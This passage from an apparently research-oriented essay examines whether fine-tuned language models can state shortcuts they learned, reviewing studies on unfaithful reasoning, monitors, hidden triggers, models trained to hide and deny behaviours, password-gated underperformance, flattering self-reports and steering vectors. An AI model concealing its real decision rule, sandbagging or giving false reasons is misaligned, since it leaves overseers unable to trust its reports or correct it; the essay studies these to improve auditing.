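| Share of responses that gave the planted wrong option | Invented clinical claim | Bare assertion of the answer |
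|---|---|---|
| All responses | 21–63% | 49–73% |
| Responses that didn't mention the cue | 2–15% | 61–88% |

When the reasoning didn't mention the clinical claim, that suggested the model hadn't relied on it, but the same inference didn't hold for the bare assertion of an answer. This is probably because a model that relies on a clinical claim needs it for its argument, whereas a bare assertion adds nothing to an argument. "Say A" is much more like the bare assertion, so a model may follow it without mentioning it in its reasoning.

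The result also depends on which text the developer reads. In the same study, the cue went unmentioned in 2% to 19% of the full reasoning traces but in 10% to 93% of the responses that a user sees. A monitoring model with guidance on what to look for caught 78% of the corrupted decisions from an open model's trace, with 5% false alarms, but at most 32% from the visible responses. If a model is known to disclose cues of a certain kind, the absence of such a cue from its full trace is therefore some evidence that the model didn't use one. But the cues in this study were sentences in the prompt, which a model can easily repeat.

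Sampling more explanations may not reveal a shortcut that is an unstated pattern. When Zaman and Srivastava drew 16 explanations per question, the chance that at least one mentioned the professor's hint rose to nearly 90% for Gemma-3-4B. For black squares, extra samples made little difference in the small models. The squares are the closer analogy to a constant answer, which is also an unstated pattern. The exact figures are doubtful because the automatic judge identified mentions with a precision of only 36%.

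If a fine-tuned model's reasoning doesn't mention a constant answer, that should count as almost no evidence that the model hasn't learned one. The loan model followed its rule in about 99.5% of cases and never stated it, even though the decisive word was often in the text it wrote. If a model does write that the answer is always A, that is a useful lead, but a developer still has to confirm it by moving the correct answer to a different option.

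## Asking a model to state the rule it learned

A developer can also ask the model, "We trained you on multiple-choice questions. How do you choose between the options?" The reply is an *articulation*, a statement of the rule the model follows. It should cover all of the model's answers, unlike a chain of thought, which accompanies a single answer.

A model fine-tuned on the baker's dataset will probably reply that it works out the number and picks the option that shows it. It could say this even if it always answers A, because anyone would guess that a model given arithmetic questions does the arithmetic. Another model might reply "I always pick A" and be right. If both models always answer A, a judge who compares their replies with the rule that the dataset's makers intended will wrongly mark the first as correct and the second as incorrect.

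### Scoring statements against behaviour

To avoid this, the tester first uses conflict items to find out which rule the model follows, then compares the model's statement with that rule.

| Behaviour on conflict items | "I work out the sum" | "I always pick A" | Something else, or nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works out the sum | true, but also the obvious guess | false | no usable report |
| Always picks A | false, although it matches the intended rule | true, although it doesn't match the intended rule | no usable report |
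| Mixes the two | half true | half true | true if it describes the mixture, such as "I pick A when I'm unsure" |

Suppose we train 20 models on the baker's file, and afterwards 14 always answer A while six still solve the problems. If all 20 say that they work out the sum, their statements score 100% against the intended rule and 30% against their behaviour. If all 20 describe themselves correctly, the two scores swap. Scoring against the intended rule therefore gives the top mark to identical statements that can't be used to distinguish the models that solve the problems from those that always answer A.

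Scoring statements against behaviour isn't enough either. If 18 of the 20 models had kept their arithmetic, guessing "I work out the sum" for every model would score 90%. The tester also has to check whether the statement changes when the behaviour does. Suppose 20% of always-A models and 1% of problem-solving models answer "I always pick A", and the rest answer "I work out the sum". An always-A model is then 20 times as likely as a problem-solving model to answer "I always pick A", so that answer is strong evidence that a model always picks A. "I work out the sum" is almost no evidence either way, because 80% of always-A models and 99% of problem-solving models give that answer.

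The tester also has to ask about the model's behaviour. If asked what it learned in training, a model that still does every sum might answer "The correct answer was always A", because that is true of the baker's file.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) calls a self-report introspective only if it is accurate and depends causally on the thing it describes. A model may correctly call itself a transformer only because training taught it to say so, which would fail the causal condition. The dependence must also be internal, meaning that the model didn't infer the answer from its own earlier outputs. For a model that always answers A, the tester can check the causal condition by retraining it on shuffled options and asking again, since the stated rule should change along with the behaviour. To meet the internal condition, the tester needs to ask in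 a fresh conversation, because a model that has just answered A ten times can infer the pattern from those answers.

*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) argues that it is often hard to establish introspection from accurate predictions of behaviour alone, and that researchers also need evidence from inside the model. A developer who only wants to know the rule needs less evidence, because a true statement of the rule is useful however the model arrived at it, as long as a model with a different rule would have given a different statement.

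### An early test of stated rules

Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans (2024), in *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?*, checked models' stated rules against their behaviour in this way. Their dataset, ArticulateRules, has 29 kinds of simple rule for labelling a string of five words True or False, such as "contains the word 'lizard'". They also tested models on altered strings, for example with a word misspelled or replaced by a synonym, to see how closely each model's classifications followed the rule. They counted a stated rule as correct if it described the model's classifications on both ordinary and altered strings, even if it differed from the rule that had generated the labels. If a model always answers A and says so, its statement should likewise count as correct.

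Sherburn and colleagues gave models labelled examples in the prompt and asked them to state the rule behind the labels. On the three rules that each model classified best, GPT-4 stated the rule correctly 72% of the time, GPT-3 7% and a smaller model called Curie 1%. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3 until it classified over 90% of both ordinary and altered strings correctly for ten kinds of rule. When they asked it to state the rule in its own words, none of its 200 answers was correct, although every prompt still contained labelled examples. After further training on correct explanations, it still scored zero on seven of the ten kinds and above 15% on only one.

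The same fine-tuned model did better when it only had to choose between two statements. It beat chance on five of the ten kinds of rule, and on nine after extra training on these choices. A model can therefore recognise a rule it can't state, which is a reason to ask in both formats.

Most of this work dates from before June 2023, so the percentages are out of date. The scoring method is less dated, but Sherburn and colleagues acknowledge that no finite test set can exclude every variant of a rule. For example, a model that passes every test for "contains 'lizard'" might be following "contains 'lizard' or 'zyrpluk'".

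### The guess a model makes before training

*LLMs struggle to verbalize their internal reasoning* (2026) gives the clearest warning about obvious guesses. The researchers trained two newer models, Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-20b, to answer a task without writing out any working. They then asked each model for the task's rules in a separate conversation, and another model that knew the rules judged the replies.

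In one task, one table gave a number for each of several Greek letters, and a second gave a colour for each number. The model saw two letters and had to name a colour, but the instructions never said how to combine the two numbers. In the main version, the model had to subtract the smaller number from the larger, and in another it had to add them. After training on the addition version, the model stated the rule correctly in a substantial fraction of replies, but the researchers later found that it had guessed addition about as often before any training.

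A tester can allow for such guesses with an *untrained-model baseline*: ask the original model the same question and count only the improvement. If the share of correct statements is p₀ before training and p₁ after it, the improvement as a share of what was possible is

(p₁ − p₀) / (1 − p₀).

With p₀ = 55% and p₁ = 60%, that is 11%. On the baker's dataset, an untrained model that sees the questions will nearly always say that it works out the sum, so the baseline leaves almost no room for that rate to rise. The model will hardly ever say that it always picks A, so even a modest rate of that answer after training would be notable.

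On tasks with less guessable rules, the models learned to follow the rules but couldn't state them. One task was a board game in which a piece can capture only from certain squares, called hot squares. The models' moves improved, but the rules they stated were made up, for instance that the square between the two pieces has to be hot. Reinforcement learning with written reasoning didn't help. Both models learned to play, but Llama went from saying that it didn't know the rules to stating wrong ones, and gpt-oss-20b kept saying that it didn't know them. The exception was sorting a list in increasing order, a rule that both models could usually state. But that is the first rule anyone would guess, and the models sometimes described it as alphabetical order.

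The researchers note that their models learned the tasks very narrowly. A model that could sort a list did notably worse at inserting one new number into a sorted list. Such narrow knowledge may be of little help when a question comes in a different form.

### Models that described their taste for risk

The best-known positive result comes from Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Tell Me About Yourself*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on choices such as $50 for certain or a 50% chance of $100, and the training answer was always the riskier option. GPT-4o wrote the 288 questions in the full training set. Each answer was a single letter, and the risky option was A in half the questions and B in the rest. Betley and colleagues removed words such as "risk" and "safe", so the data never named the tendency. They trained five models on this data and five more with every answer flipped.

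Because the letter varied, "say A" fits only half of these data. As far as the letter is concerned, this is an unconfounded arm.

They then asked seven questions, each in about ten wordings. Some asked for a word and others for a number from 0 to 100. In one indirect question, they told the model that risk-seeking agents answer in German and risk-averse agents in French, and then asked something like why cats purr. The models trained on risky choices consistently gave more risk-seeking answers than those trained on safe ones.

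One question told the model that fine-tuning had given it a certain attitude to choosing between two options, and asked which attitude, without mentioning risk. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o answered "bold" 3% of the time. The models trained on risky choices answered "bold" 52% of the time, and those trained on safe choices answered "cautious" 23% of the time. But "decisive", the most common answer before fine-tuning at 56%, still made up 39% of the answers after training on risky choices. Betley and colleagues sensibly didn't count "decisive" as a description of risk-seeking.

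The paper also compares what models said with what they did. The table gives results for models trained on smaller training sets. Its middle column shows how likely each model was to choose the riskier of two lotteries, averaged over 250 pairs.

| Training | Chose the riskier lottery | Rated its own appetite for risk (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 2.9 |
| 32 risky answers, one pass | 98% | 57.4 |
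| 128 risky answers, one pass | 95% | 21.5 |
| 128 risky answers, three passes | 97% | 53.3 |
| 32 safe answers, one pass | 10% | 2.0 |
| 128 safe answers, three passes | 9% | 6.1 |

The untrained model rated itself extremely cautious, although it chose the riskier lottery slightly more than half the time. Models trained on safe choices gave themselves about the same rating, so their accurate self-description on this question is no evidence that they learned anything about themselves. The ratings after training on risky choices are much better evidence because they moved far from the baseline. But they are a poor measure of how risk-seeking a model is, since models with almost the same behaviour gave themselves ratings from 21 to 66.

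Stronger evidence comes from models trained on the same data that learned to different degrees. Betley and colleagues varied the learning rate, and within each group the models that chose riskier lotteries also tended to rate themselves as more risk-seeking. The correlations for the two groups were 0.45 and 0.67, although the 95% confidence interval for the weaker one starts at 0.03. Models that only remembered what their dataset looked like would not produce this pattern. The confounded arm needs the same comparison between models that learned the shortcut and models that didn't.

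The data still confound seeking risk with seeking the biggest prize. Betley and colleagues varied which option had the higher expected value, so "pick the better bet on average" doesn't fit. But in their lottery test, the riskier lottery always had the highest possible prize, so a model that had learned "go for the biggest prize" would pass as risk-seeking. Such a model might accurately call itself "greedy", but their scoring counts that word as neutral, halfway between right and wrong.

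### Traits are easier to state than habits

"Always pick A" may be harder for a model to report than a taste for risk. A commenter on the 2026 study of unexplained tasks suggested that the difference comes from pre-training text, which includes many people saying that they like risk. A model that learns to choose like these people may also learn to talk like them. Text about people who subtract numbers from a table of Greek letters is rare, so learning that rule may not change how the model describes itself.

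Betley and colleagues' other experiments fit this idea loosely. Models trained to prefer small immediate rewards described themselves as short-sighted, but models trained to choose whichever bundle contained more apples gave a weaker signal, even after ten passes through the data instead of three. "Say A" is more like a preference for apples than like boldness. This evidence is only suggestive, because the experiments also differed in other ways.

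However, models can report some quite specific habits. *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, 2025) describes models fine-tuned to give certain weights to the attributes of the options they chose between. The models could report these weights accurately, and further training made their reports more accurate, including for decisions they hadn't learned through fine-tuning. Each attribute had a name that the model could use in its report. A developer could ask an always-A model the same sort of question, such as how much weight it gives to the calculated number and how much to an option's place in the list.

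By contrast, the loan model in *Do models say what they learn?* never gave nationality as a reason for its decisions, although it had learned to base them on nationality.

### The control with a meaningless trigger

Betley and colleagues also tested whether models can tell that their behaviour depends on a trigger. They trained models to play a game where they try to get the user to say a secret word. The word was "bark" if the user's message contained a code starting with 392 and "ring" if the code started with 718. Control models were trained with the same codes and words, but the code was unrelated to the word.

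The question was whether the model's behaviour depends in an unusual way on some feature of the user's message. The models with a real trigger gave "yes" an average probability of 0.95 across 20 wordings and both orders of the options. The controls, which had no trigger, gave it 0.75. If the models answer at these rates, a "yes" is only 1.27 times as likely from a model with a trigger as from a control, so the 0.95 is much weaker evidence of self-knowledge than it would seem without the controls. A "no" would be more informative, since it is five times as likely from a control.

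A question such as "Do you always pick A?" carries the same risk. Fine-tuning may make a model more likely to agree that it has any odd habit it is asked about. So the tester should also ask the unconfounded arm this question, and ask both arms whether they always pick C.

Even the models with a real trigger couldn't name it. Kutsyk and Zieliński cite later work in which models' self-reports got worse when a behaviour was tied to a trigger. Self-reports from a model that answers A only to arithmetic questions could therefore be less accurate than those from a model that answers A to everything.

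*Interim Research Report: Mechanisms of Awareness* describes a partial replication on a smaller model, Gemma 3 12B, with mixed results. The model learned to make risky or safe choices from the same kind of data, with the risky option randomly placed at A or B, and its answers about its own attitude to risk shifted to match. The trigger result did not replicate. In a first attempt, the untrained model and the control reported a trigger more often than the models that had one. In a second attempt, closer to the original set-up, the control reported a trigger less often than the models that had one, as it should, but the untrained model reported one just as often. The researchers suspect either luck or the size of the model. A tester needs both baselines, because comparing with the control alone would have made the second attempt look like a success.

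### Is the statement about this model?

A model's description of itself can match its behaviour even if the model would describe other people in much the same way. When Betley and colleagues asked their risk-seeking models about a friend called Lucy, the models tended to describe her as risk-seeking too, though less strongly than they described themselves. Training had apparently shifted their answers about people in general. Adding training examples in which other people made ordinary choices largely corrected this, even for people who weren't in the examples.

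Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested this on models with no implanted habit. They ran 12 models through nine evaluations, one of which measured how often a model drops a correct answer when the user pushes back, and asked each model to predict its own rates. The table gives the average correlation between predicted and measured rates.

| Source of the prediction | Correlation |
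|---|---|
| The model about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model about itself, shown the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model about "capable AI agents in general", shown the same questions | 0.28 |
| Other models about themselves, shown the same questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

The models predicted the behaviour of AI agents in general at least as well as their own. The most capable models were better at the general task but no better at predicting how they differed from other agents. The one reliable effect of asking about "you" was to make the answers more flattering, with predicted rates of harmful behaviours 0.15 lower than for AI agents in general.

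This is consistent with the risk experiments, because fine-tuning had pushed those models far from where they started, and a large change may be easier to report than a natural quirk. But it suggests two controls for the baker's dataset. The tester can ask the model how a typical AI model chooses between the options, and can put the same questions to a model that never saw the dataset. If an always-A model's description of itself matches both replies, the description isn't specific to that model. The tilt toward flattering answers also favors "I work out the sum" over the true statement, "I always pick A", which admits a fault.

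### When the model has lost its ability to explain

If an always-A model gives no useful description of its rule, it may have no access to the rule, or it may have lost some of its ability to explain anything. In the supervised version of the baker's dataset, every training answer is one letter long, and long training on such answers can damage a model's ability to write prose.

Evidence for this comes from *Pando*, a collection of models by Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026). They fine-tuned 720 copies of the small model Gemma-2-2B to answer yes or no to questions such as whether to buy a certain car. From 100,000 examples, each copy learned a hidden rule that depended on one to four of ten listed facts. One group trained only on the answers. A second group also learned to add the true reason, and a third learned to add a false reason based on facts that the rule ignored. All the models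 they kept reached at least 95% accuracy.

The third group shows that a model can reliably follow one rule while confidently stating another, if training rewards both. The group trained on bare answers mostly produced empty or invented continuations when a prompt began with "yes, because".

Wang and colleagues re-examined 80 of the models trained on bare answers. On a test of general conversation, these models scored 86% as high as the original Gemma, and their written reasoning on mathematics problems was easy to tell apart from the original's. One model gave no reason when asked to explain a car purchase. Wang and colleagues then used direct preference optimization to teach fresh copies of Gemma the same hidden rules, and these copies kept significantly more of the original's conversation and reasoning. Since both sets were taught the same rules, the rules can't explain why the first set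 did worse in conversation.

The 2026 study of unexplained tasks found similar damage. Its chess models, which were trained for much longer than the others, gradually lost the ability to explain their moves coherently. They lost it completely when the researchers left out general instruction data. The researchers say they can't easily distinguish a failure to explain one move from a failure to say anything about chess.

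Mixing in general conversation is therefore one way to protect speech, but it has costs. Wang and colleagues found that it changed the style of their models' written reasoning, and they recommend preference training instead. They also recommend averaging the trained weights with the original ones,

W = (1 − q) × W(original) + q × W(trained).

In one of the medical models, q = 0.8 left the implanted bias about as strong as before and restored some of what training had damaged. With an always-A model, the tester would have to repeat the conflict items after averaging, because averaging also shrinks the bonus for A.

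Two controls can detect whether fine-tuning has made a model less able to put rules into words. The unconfounded arm trains on equally short answers, so it should lose about as much of this ability. The tester can also write a rule into the prompt, such as "always pick the last option", and then ask the model what rule it is following. If the model can't state a rule that is in its prompt, its failure to state a learned rule is very weak evidence that it didn't learn one.

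### Training a model to report what it learned

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, tried to directly train models to report their learned behaviours. They fine-tuned 682 copies of one base model, each with a known behaviour, such as mentioning tidal pools in any context or giving wrong answers to mathematics questions unless the prompt contains a password. They then trained a single LoRA adapter across many of these copies, so that a copy with the adapter attached would describe its own unusual behaviour when asked. A second round of training rewarded accurate descriptions over plausible but wrong ones.

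The adapter also worked on models outside its training set. On AuditBench, a set of 56 models trained to hide a behaviour and deny it, an AI investigator found the behaviour 59% of the time with the adapter and 53% with the next-best tool. With an adapter, the share of correct descriptions rose from 38% for a model with 0.6 billion parameters to 77% for one with 14 billion. Without an adapter, it stayed below 10% at every size.

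The adapter's main weakness is that it produces false reports. When a model has no implanted behaviour, the adapter tends to make it claim one from the adapter's own training. The AuditBench models don't deliberately underperform, but 15.8% of their replies claimed that they did. The rate was 33.0% for two models that did deliberately underperform, so a single such reply is weak evidence. The adapter also missed underlying causes. One model had learned 52 habits, all aimed at scoring well under a flawed scoring system. With the adapter, it reported 16 of the habits but never their shared aim.

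The adapter's training set covers eight kinds of behaviour. The closest to a constant answer is following a simple heuristic, such as always buying the cheapest home, which 98 of the models did. Shenoy and colleagues removed explicit mentions of the heuristic from the training answers so that the adapter couldn't simply pick up the words.

One could build an adapter for position habits in the same way, training it on models that always answer B, C or D and testing it on models that always answer A. The labels would have to come from each model's answers to conflict items. Shenoy and colleagues knew each behaviour because they had written it into the training data, but a confounded dataset doesn't determine what the model learns. If every model trained on an always-B file is labelled "I always pick B", including those that still do the sums, the adapter learns to report the dataset instead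 of the behaviour.

### The full experiment

A test of whether models can report a constant answer would start with the same arithmetic questions in three arms: confounded, unconfounded and partly confounded. In the partly confounded arm, the correct option is A in a fixed share of the questions, say 90%, and another letter in the rest. Each arm needs many training runs, and the untrained model serves as a fourth group.

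The order of testing matters, because the tester should classify each model's behaviour before reading anything it says about itself.

1. Give every model conflict items and estimate s, the share of questions to which it answers A regardless. Set the limits in advance, for example "always A" above 0.9 and "works it out" below 0.1.
2. Check that the model can still explain things, using a rule written into the prompt.
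3. In a fresh conversation, ask in open form how the model chooses between options. Don't mention letters or positions.
4. Ask for a number: of 100 new questions with shuffled options, how many would the model answer with A?
5. Offer several descriptions of the rule and ask which one fits.
6. Repeat the last three steps with the untrained model, and with questions about a typical AI model instead of "you".
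7. Have a judge who doesn't know the arm sort the statements, and only then compare them with the behaviour.

The table shows what the open question should produce if statements follow behaviour and if they are only guesses from the task.

| Group | If statements follow behaviour | If statements are guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Confounded, always answers A | "I always pick A" | "I work out the sum" |
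| Confounded, still does the sums | "I work out the sum" | "I work out the sum" |
| Partly confounded | depends on s | "I work out the sum" |
| Unconfounded | "I work out the sum" | "I work out the sum" |
| Untrained | "I work out the sum" | "I work out the sum" |

Comparing the first two rows is the most useful, because those models had identical data. They should also be the same size where possible. Mishra and colleagues' larger Qwen models resisted the shortcut and would probably also be better at describing themselves, so comparing them with the smaller ones would mix up the two effects. The partly confounded arm produces models of one size with different values of s, so the tester can correlate s with the number from step 4, as Betley and colleagues did with attitudes to risk.

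If the descriptions in step 5 are labelled A and B, an always-A model will pick A whichever description is there, a problem most articulation tests don't have. Suppose the habit of answering A adds 5 to the log-odds of A, and the model otherwise favours the true description with log-odds of 1. It then picks the true description with 99.8% probability when it is labelled A and 1.8% when it is labelled B. The average is 51%, which looks like guessing. Averaging the log-odds instead gives (6 − 4)/2 = 1, or 73%, because the habit cancels out. The tester should therefore use both orders and average the log-odds, or ask for a written phrase instead of a letter.

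The number of training runs limits what the experiment can show, because even a hundred replies from one model are evidence about only that model. If three of five always-A runs state the constant and none of five problem-solving runs do, Fisher's exact test (a standard test for small counts) gives a p-value of 0.17, so the difference could easily be chance. With six of ten against none of ten, the p-value is 0.01.

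No published study appears to have trained all three arms and then asked the models for their rule. Betley and colleagues' risk experiment covers only the unconfounded arm, because the risky option appeared as A and B equally often. It is still unknown whether a model that always answers A can state that rule.

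## Why a constant change inside the model is not a constant answer

Researchers can also examine what fine-tuning changed inside a model. In a model fine-tuned on risky choices, they found almost the same change whatever the prompt. The model still answered A or B depending on which option was the gamble, so a nearly constant change inside a model does not mean that it always gives the same answer.

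Each layer of a language model produces a list of numbers, called *activations*, for every token (a word or part of a word) in the prompt. Later layers compute the answer from these activations. A *steering vector* is a fixed list of numbers, of the same length, that a researcher adds to the activations to change the model's behaviour.

Real activations have thousands of numbers per token, but two are enough for an example. Let b be a preference for the letter A and w an appetite for risk. Suppose that later layers compute

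logit(A) − logit(B) = b + w × d,

where d is +1 if option A is the gamble and −1 if option B is. The model has to read d from the prompt. It starts out slightly cautious, with b = 0 and w = −1, and chooses between $90 for certain and a 50% chance of $200. The table shows how likely it is to answer A.

| Steering vector | Gamble at A | Gamble at B |
|---|---|---|
| none | 27% | 73% |
| (5, 0), which raises b | 98% | 99.8% |
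| (0, 5), which raises w | 98% | 2% |

Neither vector changes from question to question. The first produces a constant letter, while the second, w, produces a constant preference because later layers multiply it by something that depends on the prompt. When the gamble is at A, both vectors make the model answer A with 98% probability, so training could arrive at either one if every training question had the gamble at A.

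### Letters and concepts in real models

Li and Gao (2024), in *Anchored Answers*, found something close to the first kind of vector in GPT-2. On five sets of questions where A was never correct, GPT-2 Large picked A 97.6% to 100% of the time. They traced much of this bias to a few fixed vectors stored in the model's weights. The main one in GPT-2 Large most strongly promotes the tokens "A" and "An". Changing these vectors raised accuracy, but just avoiding A would also have raised it.

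A vector can also encode an answer's position. Tang, Duan and Cai (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?*, had Llama-3.2-3B write multiple-choice questions and added a vector before the model wrote the options. In over 22% of the cases where the model would have put the correct answer at A, it put the correct answer at B instead.

For a concept vector to produce a varying letter, the model has to choose an option by its content before it chooses a letter. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, found signs of this order in Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B. They trained probes to read the winning option from the activations, and right after the last option, a probe could already find the winner's position in the list. When they reassigned the letters, this probe still found the winner's position but not its new letter, which became readable only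 just before the answer. However, editing the early signal alone hardly changed the answer, so the model may not use it in the form that the probe reads.

A vector's effect therefore depends on the layer at which it acts. At the last layer, no later computation can combine it with the prompt, so it can only favour the same tokens whatever the prompt. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train such a vector for mathematics. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it mainly made the model start its solutions with "To", and adding "To" to the end of the prompt gave about 75% of the vector's gain in accuracy.

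### What fine-tuning on risky choices added

In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B on risky choices like those Betley and colleagues had used. A LoRA adapter on layer 22 alone worked as well as adapters on every layer. To find the vector that the adapter adds, they subtracted the layer's output without the adapter from its output with it.

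They did this for 20 tokens of a training question and 20 tokens of a passage about Admiral Nelson's pursuit of the French fleet in 1805. To compare the 40 vectors, they used cosine similarity,

cos(u, v) = u · v / (|u| |v|),

which is 1 if two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Almost all the pairs had an absolute value close to 1. The adapter was therefore adding a vector along the same line to a text about naval history as to a question about bets.

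This alone doesn't show that the change is constant. Cosine similarity ignores length, and taking the absolute value hides the sign, so the adapter could add a lot on one token and subtract a little on another. *Interim Research Report: Mechanisms of Awareness*, an earlier account of the same project, partly answers this concern. It found signed cosine similarities close to 1 for all but the first of about 90 tokens in a passage about poetry, so the direction didn't flip among those tokens.

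In a more direct test, Wang and colleagues replaced the adapter with a single vector, trained from scratch and added only at the last token before the answer. The model still chose different letters on different questions, even though the vector was always the same. The vector did at least as well as the adapter at making the model describe its attitude to risk. According to the interim report, it also did better than the layer-22 adapter on held-out choices. Always answering A would have been right only about half the time, whereas adapters on all layers reached about 97%.

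The vector from the adapter trained on safe choices also seems to represent a concept. Its closest tokens include "cautious", "lowering" and words for "reduce" in several languages, and among the furthest are "thrilling" and "exhilarating". But the researchers also trained a vector directly for safe choices. Its similarity to the adapter's vector was only about 0.5, and its closest token was "titleImageUrl". So two quite different vectors can have much the same effect, and a list of nearby tokens can be uninformative. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) explains that such lists leave out what later layers do to the vector. A vector may therefore favour A even if "A" is missing from its list.

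The same work found that fixed vectors, with no other training, could match full reinforcement learning on standard mathematics tests. A constant change can therefore also make a model better at the intended rule. In image generators, *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) found that vectors trained by reinforcement learning improved the models more than full training did. On the baker's dataset, training in both the confounded and unconfounded arms might amount to adding a fixed vector, which would push the model towards A in one arm and towards the option that shows 34 in the other.

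### How one vector can respond to a trigger

Wang and colleagues also trained Gemma to choose the gamble if the prompt contained a trigger and the safe option otherwise. A single vector produced this behavior with nearly 100% accuracy on new examples in the same format, even though they added it whether or not the prompt contained the trigger.

Their proposed explanation relies on *attention*, the part of a model that moves information between tokens:

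1. Every token in the prompt has a *key*, which determines how easily other tokens find it, and a *value*, which is the information they copy from it.
2. The last token has a *query*. The better the query matches a token's key, the more of that token's value the last token copies.
3. Adding a fixed vector x to the last token changes its query by a fixed amount, Qx, where Q is a matrix of the model's weights.
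4. If Qx matches the trigger's key, the last token now attends strongly to the trigger when it is present.
5. If the trigger's value happens to point towards risk, copying it makes the model choose the gamble. Without the trigger, there is nothing to copy.

Suppose the last token attends equally to ten tokens, one of which is the trigger. If the vector raises the trigger's matching score by 4, the trigger's share of the attention rises from 10% to e⁴/(e⁴ + 9) = 86%. Suppose also that the trigger's value favours the gamble by 5 when copied in full, and that the vector itself favours the safe option by 2. With the trigger, the total is 0.86 × 5 − 2 = 2.3 in favour of the gamble, so the model chooses it with 91% probability. Without the trigger, the total is −2 and the probability is 12%.

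*Don't Lose Focus* (2026) shows that when a vector changes the query, it redirects attention only if it changes the keys' scores by different amounts. Adding the same amount to every score leaves each key's share of attention unchanged.

Wang and colleagues tested the explanation by putting the original model's queries back into the steered model at the last token. When they did this in all layers, the trigger stopped working. This is good evidence that the trigger needs the changed queries to work, but it doesn't show that the trigger's value points towards risk. Wang and colleagues call the evidence preliminary.

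Some steering works mostly without redirecting attention. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) studied vectors that make a model refuse requests or stop refusing them. Freezing all attention scores reduced the effect by only 8.83%, so these vectors acted mostly by changing the information that attention heads copy, rather than which tokens they attend to. But refusal steering did not require the model to detect a trigger.

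For the baker's dataset, one fixed vector could therefore make the model say A to arithmetic questions and answer history questions properly. Even if a researcher found that fine-tuning had added exactly the same vector to every prompt, they still wouldn't know how the model answers history questions.

### Why the model didn't report its trigger

Gemma followed its trigger but couldn't reliably report having one in either of the researchers' two attempts. In the interim report, the researchers consider luck, the model's size, and a bug that reversed a sign as possible explanations, but they think the second attempt ruled out the bug.

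A commenter offered another explanation. In the first attempt, the model had learned to be safe whenever the trigger was absent, so it may have learned to deny having a hidden trigger because having one sounds unsafe. The researchers replied that the second attempt had also failed, even though they had trained that model to behave normally without the trigger. They agreed that risk might be a poor subject for this test.

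The attention mechanism may also explain the poor reporting of the trigger. If the vector works by detecting the trigger in the prompt, it would have nothing to detect in a question that doesn't contain it. The commenter proposed testing this by including the trigger in the question, but nobody in the discussion reported a result. Using a single vector probably isn't the cause, since ordinary LoRA adapters also did poorly at reporting the trigger.

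A letter vector might be hard for the model to report for a different reason. The risk vector changes both the model's choices and its self-description, presumably because the model uses the same concept for both. A bonus for the token "A" might only make the model begin its reply with "A".

### The smallest adapters that are enough

Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest change that lets a model describe a learned behaviour (*Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*). They used three of Betley and colleagues' settings: risky choices, insecure code and the secret-word game. The table gives the share of replies that correctly described the behaviour.

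| What they changed | Risky choices | Insecure code | Secret word "ring" | Secret word "spring" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-32 adapters on all layers | 100% | 82% | 72% | 68% |
| Rank-1 adapter on one layer | 100% | 85% | 66% | 56% |
| Fixed vector extracted from the rank-1 adapter | 100% | 76% | 64% | 53% |
| Fixed vector trained directly | 100% | 87% | 66% | 61% |

An adapter's *rank* is the number of independent directions in which it can change a layer's output. A rank-1 adapter multiplies one fixed vector B by a number that depends on the input x:

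change = B × (a · x).

The adapter's changes therefore always lie along one line, whatever it has learned. Cosine similarities of 1 or −1 between these changes follow from the design and are not evidence of whether the model learned the rule. A fixed vector, which lacks the factor a · x, did almost as well, and this result is more informative.

These results don't include the untrained models' scores, so it is somewhat uncertain how much the training added. Bozoukov and colleagues partly make up for this by testing vectors from the wrong setting. A risk vector produced correct descriptions of insecure code in only 18% to 22% of replies, and code vectors produced correct descriptions for risk in 10% to 11%. The two kinds of vector also had cosine similarities between −0.27 and 0.19. So there seems to be no general direction for self-description that a developer could add to an always-A model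 to make it describe that behavior.

### What an internal test would have to show

A researcher's label for a vector is weak evidence of what the vector does. *Beyond Bias Scores* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested vectors meant to reduce stereotyped answers. In Qwen2.5-7B, the vector made the model switch to "unknown" on 20.8% of 1,500 questions that had a definite answer. Much of the apparent reduction in bias came from the model answering less often.

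Letters can get into a concept vector in a similar way. A common method takes the average activations for the desired answer and subtracts the average for the other answer. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, randomised which answer was A, because otherwise the vector might have captured the difference between "A" and "B". Their vectors still often worked better when the desired answer had a particular letter, though the letter varied between datasets. In some datasets, steering moved the model away from the desired answer on almost half the questions. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, later found that steering worked better when the individual activation differences being averaged pointed in similar directions.

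Such randomisation isn't possible with the baker's file. Subtracting the activations for wrong answers from those for right ones would give a vector that mixes "correct" with "A" in unknown proportions. The differences could also agree closely with one another because they all include the letter.

A useful internal test therefore has to keep the vector fixed and move the options. With two options, let Δ₁ be the change that the vector causes in logit(A) − logit(B) when the target text is at A, and Δ₂ the change when it is at B. Then

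letter part = (Δ₁ + Δ₂)/2, and content part = (Δ₁ − Δ₂)/2.

| Vector | Δ₁ | Δ₂ | Letter part | Content part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favours A | +5 | +5 | 5 | 0 |
| Favours the target text | +5 | −5 | 0 | 5 |
| Mixture | +7 | −3 | 2 | 5 |

The "letter part" includes any preference for the first position, so the tester also needs lists in which A isn't first. With the baker's four options, the tester would put 34 in each position in turn. Mishra and colleagues used the same logic, without looking inside the model, when they swapped the killing and honest-work options.

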